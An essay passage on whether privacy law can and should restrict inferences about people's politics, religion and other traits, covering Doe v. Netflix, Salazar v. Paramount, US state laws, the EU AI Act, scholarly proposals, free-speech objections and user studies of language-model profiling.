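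Netflix argued that the file was anonymous because it identified subscribers only by number. The plaintiffs replied that researchers had already identified individual subscribers, according to Proskauer's *Netflix sued for largest voluntary privacy breach to date* (2009). If someone could trace a numbered row to a person, Netflix had arguably disclosed what that person watched, which the Video Privacy Protection Act forbids.

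The Act's minimum damages made this a serious threat:

500,000 × $2,500 = $1.25 billion

Netflix was also planning a second contest, for which it would release subscribers' ZIP codes, ages and genders, according to Queerty's *Netflix Accidentally Told Everyone If You’re Gay*. The plaintiffs asked the court to stop it. In March 2010, after the Federal Trade Commission had also raised concerns, Netflix settled the case and cancelled the second contest. No court decided whether the first release had broken the law.

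Doe v. Netflix is good evidence against the strongest version of the view that disclosure law cannot reach inference. Doe was worried about what people would conclude from the films she watched, and a disclosure law, the Video Privacy Protection Act, helped keep more such data from reaching them. But the law could help only because Netflix held the records and had promised to keep them private. If Doe had posted the same ratings on IMDb under her own name, she would have had no claim under the Act against someone who read them and guessed her orientation.

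### Who counts as a video customer

In *Salazar v. Paramount Global* (2026), the Supreme Court is considering how many people the Act protects. Michael Salazar subscribed to an online newsletter from 247Sports, a sports news website owned by Paramount, and watched videos on the site. He says Paramount gave Facebook his Facebook ID and viewing history without his consent. The Act protects any "subscriber of goods or services" from a video provider, and the question is whether those words cover everything such a company offers or only its audiovisual products.

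Two federal appeals courts have chosen the broad reading and two the narrow one. At the hearing on 14 October 2026, Justice Elena Kagan said that companies could easily ask for consent or "stop selling people's private information", as Kunzelman (2026) reports in *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look*. Paramount's lawyers argued that Salazar was trying to turn a law about video shops into a ban on targeted advertising.

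Observers disagree about how the hearing went. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, thought the court would probably side with Salazar, though several justices might limit such lawsuits in other ways. Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* reported that several justices seemed hesitant about reading the law broadly. The court had not ruled by early December.

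If Salazar wins, more companies will need consent before they pass on viewing histories, so advertisers and data brokers will have fewer private lists from which to infer politics or religion. If Paramount wins, the Act will not protect people who sign up for a newsletter and watch free clips. Either way, the case is about what a company did with records it held, so the ruling is unlikely to affect ratings that people publish themselves.

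### Information that is already public

Newer American privacy laws cover far more than videos and books, but most exempt public information. Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act, which many other states have used as a model, lets people see, correct and delete the personal data a business holds about them. Its definition of personal data excludes anything the business reasonably believes a person has lawfully made available to the general public, unless the person restricted it to a specific audience. The law would therefore protect quietharbor's shelf if only friends could see it, but not if it were public.

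It is less clear whether a guess based on public information is also exempt. A broker could argue that the label "liberal" comes entirely from exempt data, and quietharbor could answer that the label was never public. Virginia's law does not settle the point, although California's attorney general took quietharbor's side in a similar dispute about government records. Virginia also requires consent for processing data that reveal religious beliefs, a health diagnosis or sexual orientation, but not data that reveal political opinions.

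Colorado's privacy rules expressly cover "sensitive data inferences", such as guesses about religion, health or sexual orientation, and generally require consent for them. But the rules define these as inferences from personal data, and Colorado, like Virginia, does not treat public information as personal data, so the rules may not cover a guess made only from a public reading list. Colorado's list of sensitive traits also omits politics.

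Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that infer people's political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, but only those that categorise people individually "based on their biometric data". The Act defines biometric data as the result of technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and gives facial images and fingerprints as examples. "Behavioural" here refers to measurable features such as the way someone walks or types, not to their choice of films.

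Whether the ban applies depends on the source of the data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, for example, a system may not analyse the faces in people's social media photos to guess their politics and send them political messages. This ban would not apply if the system guessed their politics from the films they rated. The European Parliament had pushed for the ban as part of wider restrictions on biometric surveillance, and EU legislators left most other personal data to the GDPR.

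The AI Act's ban on social scoring could also apply to film ratings. It covers scores based on people's social behaviour or on their "known, inferred or predicted" characteristics, if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. An employer who rejected applicants because of a score built from their film ratings might break this rule. The ban would not apply to a company that produced the same score but did nothing harmful with it.

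### Why consent does not solve the problem

Many privacy laws let people agree to uses of their data that would otherwise be forbidden. Barocas and Nissenbaum argued in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014) that consent cannot justify these uses when companies look for unexpected patterns. To agree meaningfully, people must know what they are agreeing to, but the company may not know what its data will reveal until it has analysed them.

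Quietharbor might have started the shelf in 2012, when no language model could interpret it. No privacy notice from that year could have described what a model would infer in 2026. Even today, quietharbor would have to consider what a model could infer from the books together as well as separately, and sixty titles make 1,770 pairs. Any notice short enough to read would leave out important information.

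Barocas and Nissenbaum's other objection is that people who do consent can expose those who don't. They call this the "tyranny of the minority". Suppose that a book website has a million users and only 20,000 of them, or 2%, state their politics. Half of these are liberals. The book on black holes is on the shelves of 600 of the 10,000 liberals and 400 of the 10,000 others, so its likelihood ratio is:

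(600 / 10,000) / (400 / 10,000) = 1.5

The website can now apply this ratio to the other 980,000 users, who never told it anything about politics. Suppose that quietharbor is one of the 600 liberals who own the book and withdraws consent. The ratio falls only to:

(599 / 9,999) / (400 / 10,000) ≈ 1.498

Quietharbor's decision to refuse consent makes almost no difference, even to guesses about quietharbor. The guesses will be less accurate if people who state their politics differ from those who don't, as Cohen and Ruths found on Twitter, but people can't control the size of that error by refusing consent.

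With a language model, the minority is everyone who has written about who reads what. Most of them never gave data to a profiler, and none could have withheld consent on quietharbor's behalf. Barocas and Nissenbaum would keep consent, but they think data users also need duties like those of doctors. Patients can sign a medical consent form they only partly understand because doctors have duties to them that a signature doesn't remove.

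In *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, Solow-Niederman (2022) argues that privacy law concentrates on the relationship between a person and the organisation that collects their data, and on giving that person control. Machine learning brings in another organisation, which makes inferences from the data and may have no dealings with the people affected. This second organisation can also combine many people's data into a pattern that isn't about anyone in particular, then apply it to someone whose data it never had.

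She therefore wants the law to manage the relationships among people, collectors and processors, including how collectors and processors depend on each other. In quietharbor's case, a regulator could make Goodreads responsible for which companies get its users' shelves in bulk and what they do with them. This would work best where Goodreads has a contract with the company receiving the data, and less well against a broker that copies public pages without permission, because Goodreads could only try to block or sue it.

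Consent may still be worth having for ordinary disclosures. Salazar could easily have understood a message asking whether Paramount could tell Facebook which videos he watched. He would have found it much harder to judge what Facebook might infer from them.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Critics of disclosure-based law have proposed several replacements, which are easiest to compare using one example. Suppose quietharbor has rated forty films on a public website, and a company uses a language model to label the account "probably liberal". The company sells the label to a political campaign, which emails quietharbor to ask for money. The company also sells the label to a firm that screens job applicants, and an employer rejects quietharbor because of it.

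Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a new right in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). It would cover "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that damage someone's privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before making such an inference, an organisation would have to justify three things:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose or decision
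3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

People could also challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards. A company could then no longer defend a guess just by showing that it had recorded the model's output correctly, a defence that the case of the Irish exam candidate left open.

The employer's use of the label should fail this test, since an applicant's politics are irrelevant to almost every job. The campaign's use is more debatable, because a campaign has a reason to care how people vote. But the company would still have to show that film ratings reliably predict politics. It could not cite published research for this, because nobody seems to have measured how accurately a language model can guess people's politics from film ratings alone.

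The main objection to the right is that people disagree about what is "acceptable". A campaign manager may see a film rating as fair evidence, while the person who posted it finds that use creepy. Courts or regulators would have to decide, one industry at a time, and until they did, companies would judge whether their own guesses were acceptable. Wachter and Mittelstadt also recognise that companies may use trade secrecy to avoid explaining their methods.

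The reliability requirement is meant to protect people's politics, but it could also give companies a reason to collect more data about them. To prove that its guesses about politics are accurate, a company has to check them against real answers, which means asking many people how they vote or buying the answers from someone else.

### Regulating what people do with data

In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) argues against giving some types of data special protection, because modern inference makes the categories unworkable. If they include inferred traits, they cover nearly all data, as critics of the European rulings also complain, and if they don't, companies can easily get around them. The categories also distract from the harm people can do with ordinary data, such as using a home address to stalk someone. Solove wants the law to focus on how organisations use data and on the resulting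 harm or risk.

Under this approach, it doesn't matter whether a film rating counts as political data. The campaign's email does little harm, so the law could allow it with light safeguards, such as an easy way to unsubscribe. The employer's rejection deprives quietharbor of a job, so the law could forbid it whether or not the label was correct, and whether it came from film ratings, a magazine subscription or a neighbour's gossip.

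Solove's approach therefore fits the evidence on accuracy better than a list of sensitive data types does. It calls for close attention when someone bases a serious decision on a weak clue, but little when nobody acts on the clue.

The biggest weakness of Solove's approach is that harm can be hard to foresee, detect or prove. The company that sells the label may not know how buyers will use it, and a campaign could resell its list to an employer. If regulators wait until an applicant is turned down for a job, they act too late, and the applicant may never learn why. A list of protected categories is simpler, because legislators can write it in a paragraph and companies can follow it without estimating risks. Solove accepts that his approach is more complicated, but argues that the simpler one doesn't work.

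American courts also tend to recognise harm only after disclosure. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court held that the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses could sue for damages over the false alerts, but the other 6,332 could not because nobody outside the agency had seen the false information. A law based on harm would need a broader definition of harm to cover a company that labelled quietharbor a liberal and kept the label for later.

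### Judging a guess by its context

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), starts from the idea that people expect different rules in different parts of life. Patients tell doctors things they would not tell an employer, and they don't expect the doctor to pass them on. Under the theory, sharing information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. The theory describes each flow of information by five features so that two cases can be compared.

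| Feature | On the film website | In job screening |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it is about | Quietharbor | Quietharbor |
| Sender | Quietharbor | Screening firm |
| Recipient | Other film fans | Employer |
| Type of information | Opinions of films | Political leaning |
| Terms | Shared to discuss films | Sold without quietharbor's knowledge |

Everything except the person has changed, so the screening breaks the norms under which quietharbor posted the ratings. Under the theory, the ratings aren't open to any use just because anyone can read them. The theory therefore directly counters the exemption for public information, which treats a film fan and an employer as the same audience.

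A practice that breaks a norm may still be justified, because some new practices are better than the old ones. Nissenbaum would next ask whether the new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting it enters. The purpose of hiring is to find people who can do the job, and knowing quietharbor's politics doesn't help with that. The campaign has a better case. Many American states record which party voters register with, and campaigns routinely use those records, so a campaign that guesses someone's party may not depart far from what people expect.

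The difficulty is deciding what the norms are. Chen and colleagues found that people disagree widely about whether looking into someone's public information invades their privacy. Norms can also weaken when a practice that breaks them is repeated. If employers screen applicants' film ratings for long enough, people may come to expect it and no longer see it as breaking a norm. Nissenbaum's test of purpose is meant to guard against this, but people also disagree about the purposes of politics and hiring.

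Inference creates a further problem, because the theory describes flows of information and a guess produces information that nobody sent. Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) considers whether the norms for some data are sufficient for whatever people infer from them. For film ratings the answer is probably no, since film fans' habits don't establish who may know how someone votes. The theory has little to assess if a neighbour reads the list and guesses quietharbor's politics, because nothing passes to anybody else. If the neighbour asks a chatbot to guess instead, there is at least a flow to assess, because the titles go to an AI company and a political label comes back.

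## The case against restricting inference

Few people would want the law to stop a neighbour from looking at quietharbor's shelf and guessing how quietharbor votes. Some American legal scholars would give companies much of the same freedom. Volokh (2000), in *Personalization, Privacy, and the First Amendment*, points out that people constantly learn about each other from what others do, buy and look at, and computers make it easier to record and combine what they learn.

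### Privacy law as a limit on speech

In *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy* (2000), Volokh argues that a right to control information about oneself is "a right to have the government stop you from speaking about me". The First Amendment to the US Constitution generally bars the government from restricting speech, and he finds no existing exception broad enough to cover true statements about people's habits and purchases.

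He does accept legal protection for privacy when someone has promised it. A doctor who takes on a patient implicitly agrees to keep the patient's information confidential, and a court can enforce that agreement. He tentatively thinks legislators may treat other transactions, possibly including video and book sales, as carrying the same implied promise unless the seller clearly disclaims it. But a stranger who reads quietharbor's public shelf has made no such promise.

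Volokh mainly worries that if the government may ban true statements because they are distressing or of no public concern, people will cite that ban as a precedent for suppressing hostile product reviews, sexual material or offensive opinions. He admits that privacy restrictions themselves "just don't get my blood boiling". This part of his case is therefore a prediction that courts could not limit a new exception to free speech to privacy cases, and it won't persuade anyone who trusts courts to do that.

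Volokh also limited his argument to communication, so it clearly covers a broker that sells the label "liberal", but not a company that generates the label and keeps it. In *Is Data Speech?*, Bambauer (2014) fills this gap by arguing that freedom of speech includes a right to create knowledge. To decide whether a law interferes with that right, she looks at the government's motive. A city that paints over the streak a crashed car left on a barrier destroys information, but not to keep anyone ignorant. If Congress ordered the destruction of climate records, it would be acting because of what people might learn from them, so courts would have to examine its reasons. By this test, they would also have to examine the reasons for a law against inferring politics from book titles.

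In one of Bambauer's examples, a mother doubted what her daughter's fiancé had said about his past. A private investigator helped her learn that he had children in several states and faced claims for unpaid child support. Because the investigator's report also mentioned some of his bank accounts, it counted as a consumer report, and the mother was liable under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Bambauer thinks the law punished the mother for sensibly checking a hunch.

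Bambauer expects some narrow privacy laws to remain valid, such as those that protect people's seclusion at home or the confidentiality of medical care. Her argument also applies less well to guesses than to records. She defines data as a fixed record of a fact and assumes throughout that it is accurate, whereas the guess that quietharbor votes Democratic may be false and is more like an opinion. American law protects opinions too, but a broker that sells guesses as facts can't easily claim to be creating knowledge.

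### Doctors' prescriptions and the Supreme Court

The strongest legal support for this view comes from *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), a U.S. Supreme Court case about records of which drugs each doctor prescribes. Pharmacies sold these records to data companies, whose reports helped drug manufacturers decide which doctors to visit and what to say to them. In 2007, Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records or letting anyone use them for marketing without the doctor's consent. It also barred manufacturers from using them for that purpose. Researchers, insurers, journalists and the state could still use them.

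The court struck down these restrictions by six votes to three. It held that Vermont had singled out one kind of message, marketing, and one group of speakers, the manufacturers. The state therefore had to show at least that the law directly advanced a substantial interest and was designed to achieve it. Vermont said it was protecting doctors' privacy, but the court rejected that argument because the law let almost everyone except marketers have the records. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, would have treated the law as ordinary regulation of business.

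The majority in the case found "a strong argument" that data is speech but said it didn't need to decide the point, because the law would fail even if the records were a mere commodity. People sometimes cite the case as if it had settled the question. The majority also wrote that a law allowing sale or disclosure in only a few well-justified circumstances would present "quite a different case".

The ruling makes it harder for American law to regulate uses of data instead of types of data. A ban on rejecting job applicants for their inferred politics restricts conduct, but a ban on using the same inference to write campaign emails restricts speech. If universities and state agencies could still use the inference, the second ban would closely resemble Vermont's. Under the court's reasoning, a general ban on selling such inferences, with a few narrow exceptions, might be easier to defend than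 a ban aimed only at campaigns.

Other scholars think the court has gone too far. Bhagwat, in *When Speech Is Not "Speech"*, argues that the court has defined speech to include all sharing of information while demanding extremely strong reasons for any law that regulates protected speech by its content. He thinks this puts unsustainable pressure on free speech law. The First Amendment does not bind European legislators, who have to balance free expression against privacy.

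### Believing, publishing and acting

One reply to Volokh and Bambauer is that forming a belief, publishing it and acting on it deserve different treatment. A visitor who looks at the shelf and privately thinks "liberal" has only formed a belief, and a law against that would police thought. If the visitor posts the guess on a forum, quietharbor may lose friends or attract abuse. An employer who rejects quietharbor because of the post has acted on the belief and has little free-speech defence. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in the Vermont case that a ban on race-based hiring can require employers to take down "White Applicants Only" signs.

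Volokh similarly distinguishes speech from conduct. He imagines a health insurer that learns someone buys a lot of pizza and steak, infers a higher risk of heart disease and raises that person's premium. He argues that the government may forbid insurers to set prices this way, but generally may not stop people from telling an insurer what someone eats just because the insurer might then break the law.

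The distinction between inferring a trait and acting on it works less well for software. When a broker's model labels 100,000 accounts, nobody forms a belief about the account quietharbor, and the broker creates the label only to sell it. Protecting that label does little for freedom of thought. The distinction is also hard to apply to recommenders that never record a label, because they infer and act in one step.

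Motives are also hard to prove. An employer who has seen the label can reject quietharbor and claim the reason was a lack of experience. Bambauer accepts that enforcing discrimination law can justify narrow limits on what employers ask applicants. The same reasoning could support a ban on asking a chatbot about an applicant's religion, although she does not discuss that case.

### What society gains from inference

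Recommendation is the most familiar benefit of inference. A website that detects quietharbor's diabetes guides can suggest a newer edition with current advice, which could be very helpful if quietharbor has a diabetic child at home. A law requiring explicit consent before software draws any health-related conclusion might prevent that suggestion. The website could ask for consent, but the people who most need the advice may not want to discuss their reasons with a bookseller.

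Researchers also need to connect people's behaviour with their traits. Bambauer gives the example of Vioxx, an arthritis drug that by one estimate caused at least 88,000 heart attacks before its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004. One researcher calculated that seven million patient records would have exposed the danger in under three years, and 100 million in three months. Bambauer also suggests that records of food purchases could show whether salt is bad for people.

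Such examples show the value of analysing large numbers of records, but they don't show that anyone needs to infer a particular person's traits. Researchers studying salt need to know what happens to people who buy a lot of it, but they can discard the names. Volokh's insurer would want the same purchase records to judge one customer. A law could allow the study and forbid the insurer's use if it carefully distinguished the two.

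Checks for discrimination are a harder case, because they may need the very traits that a law would forbid anyone to infer. Suppose that a job website's software shortlists 50% of applicants from one religious group and 30% from another of the same size. The website has never asked about religion, so it can't see the difference. An auditor has a model guess each applicant's group, and 80% of the guesses are right for both groups. The shortlisting rates by guessed group are then:

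First group: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 46%

Second group: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 30% = 34%

The gap appears to be 12 percentage points instead of 20, but the auditor can still see it. If the auditor knows how often the model is wrong, dividing by 0.8 − 0.2 recovers the true gap:

12 / 0.6 = 20

A language model's guesses about private traits can help auditors detect whether shortlisting software treats a group unfairly, even when the guesses are too unreliable to justify a decision about one person. Correcting for the model's mistakes works only if they are unrelated to who gets shortlisted. If the model and the software rely on the same stereotypes, the audit could give the wrong answer.

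Xin and colleagues inferred gender for a related purpose, to make recommendations fairer. An auditor could delete the labels after calculating the rates, but a broker needs to keep them attached to people. A restriction could therefore exempt audits, although someone would have to check that companies didn't use the exemption as an excuse to build profiles.

### How people react to inferences about themselves

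There is less reason to restrict inference if most people don't mind software drawing conclusions about them. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* with 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States. They built a tool that drew inferences from up to 100 of each person's recent conversations and linked each inference to the messages behind it. Participants explored the results for about 15 minutes and then rated about 12 inferences each, 215 in total. Participants chose half of the inferences they rated, and the tool chose the rest because they were especially sensitive.

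Participants were mostly curious rather than upset. They rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, and their average comfort with the system making them was 4.0 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising.

The answers changed when the researchers asked who could use an inference. The table gives average comfort on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral.

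| Type of inference | AI company, to improve chats | Advertisers, to choose ads | Other tools, to act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| Interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| Relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

The first column supports the case against restrictions, because people generally accepted inferences that improved a service they had chosen. The other two columns support judging an inference by who receives it. Even inferences about interests, which people were most willing to share, scored below neutral when advertisers would use them.

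Participants wanted to correct or withdraw wrong inferences, and to restrict who could use some of the accurate ones. Some wanted inferences to expire when a task ended, or wanted the company to ask before sharing anything with outsiders. One person objected that the system had inferred a personal interest in acting from a brainstorming session for a course. These requests suggest that people want more control than a single off switch would give them, though such controls wouldn't help quietharbor against a guess that a stranger makes in private.

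Monteiro and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory. Their participants were fairly young, knew a lot about AI and had themselves given the conversations to the company. The study provides little evidence about how someone would feel if a stranger inferred their religion from a public reading list.

A larger study used data closer to public traces. In *The Neighborhood* (2026), Yu, Simón and Wilson asked 262 people to spend at least five minutes on what looked like a new social network, where language models wrote the other users' posts. Participants created profiles, posted, liked and followed. The researchers waited until afterwards to reveal that they could use GPT-4o to guess each person's age, gender, region and personality from this activity, and to ask permission.

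Of the 262 people, 218 received a profile. GPT-4o correctly inferred gender for 78%, in a sample that was about half men, and age for 43%. Some people had typed their location into their own profiles, so the model had little need to infer their region. Participants described themselves as surprised, impressed or "freaked out", and some were pleased that the model had underestimated their age.

After the experience, 56.7% of participants expected to think more carefully about what their online actions might reveal. This gives some support to the case for educating users rather than restricting inference. It also supports the opposite worry about chilling effects, since thinking more carefully may mean posting less. The study did not ask the same questions beforehand, so it can't show how much anyone's views changed. It also did not check whether participants later behaved differently, or ask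 what controls they wanted.

The other 44 participants, about one in six, did not get a profile, apparently because they declined when asked. Most people were willing to let a model profile them, which helps the case for allowing inference, but a substantial minority opted out, a choice that people with public bookshelves usually don't get. Some of the 44 may have wanted to finish sooner, since the payment was the same either way.

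### Agreement on decisions, disagreement on sales

The two sides agree on some restrictions. Defenders of free inference accept that the law can forbid employers to discriminate. Bambauer accepts that legislators may stop lenders from using borrowers' purchase histories, although she thinks such a rule could hurt poor people who reliably repay their debts. Visa decisions should be even easier to restrict because, as Volokh points out, government agencies have no free speech rights against their own government. A law that stopped officials from inferring applicants' religion from their reading would protect readers without restricting private speech.

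| What someone does | Volokh and Bambauer | Supporters of stronger privacy law |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour guesses and tells nobody | Allow | Mostly allow |
| A broker sells the label "liberal" | Generally allow, unless the broker promised confidentiality | Require consent or a justification first |
| A campaign uses the label to send emails | Generally allow | Disagree among themselves |
| An employer rejects someone because of the label | The law may forbid it | Forbid |
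| An official refuses a visa because of the label | The law may forbid it | Forbid |

Volokh and his opponents disagree most about the broker. Volokh accepts that laws against discrimination are imperfect, but thinks the government may not make up for their weaknesses by suppressing speech. His opponents answer that a rejected applicant can rarely prove what an employer knew, so the law has to stop the label from reaching the employer. How often regulators could catch employers and lenders who misuse inferences is partly a factual question, and a good answer might persuade some people on either side, but not someone who thinks selling a guess about quietharbor's politics is wrong even if no buyer ever acts on it.
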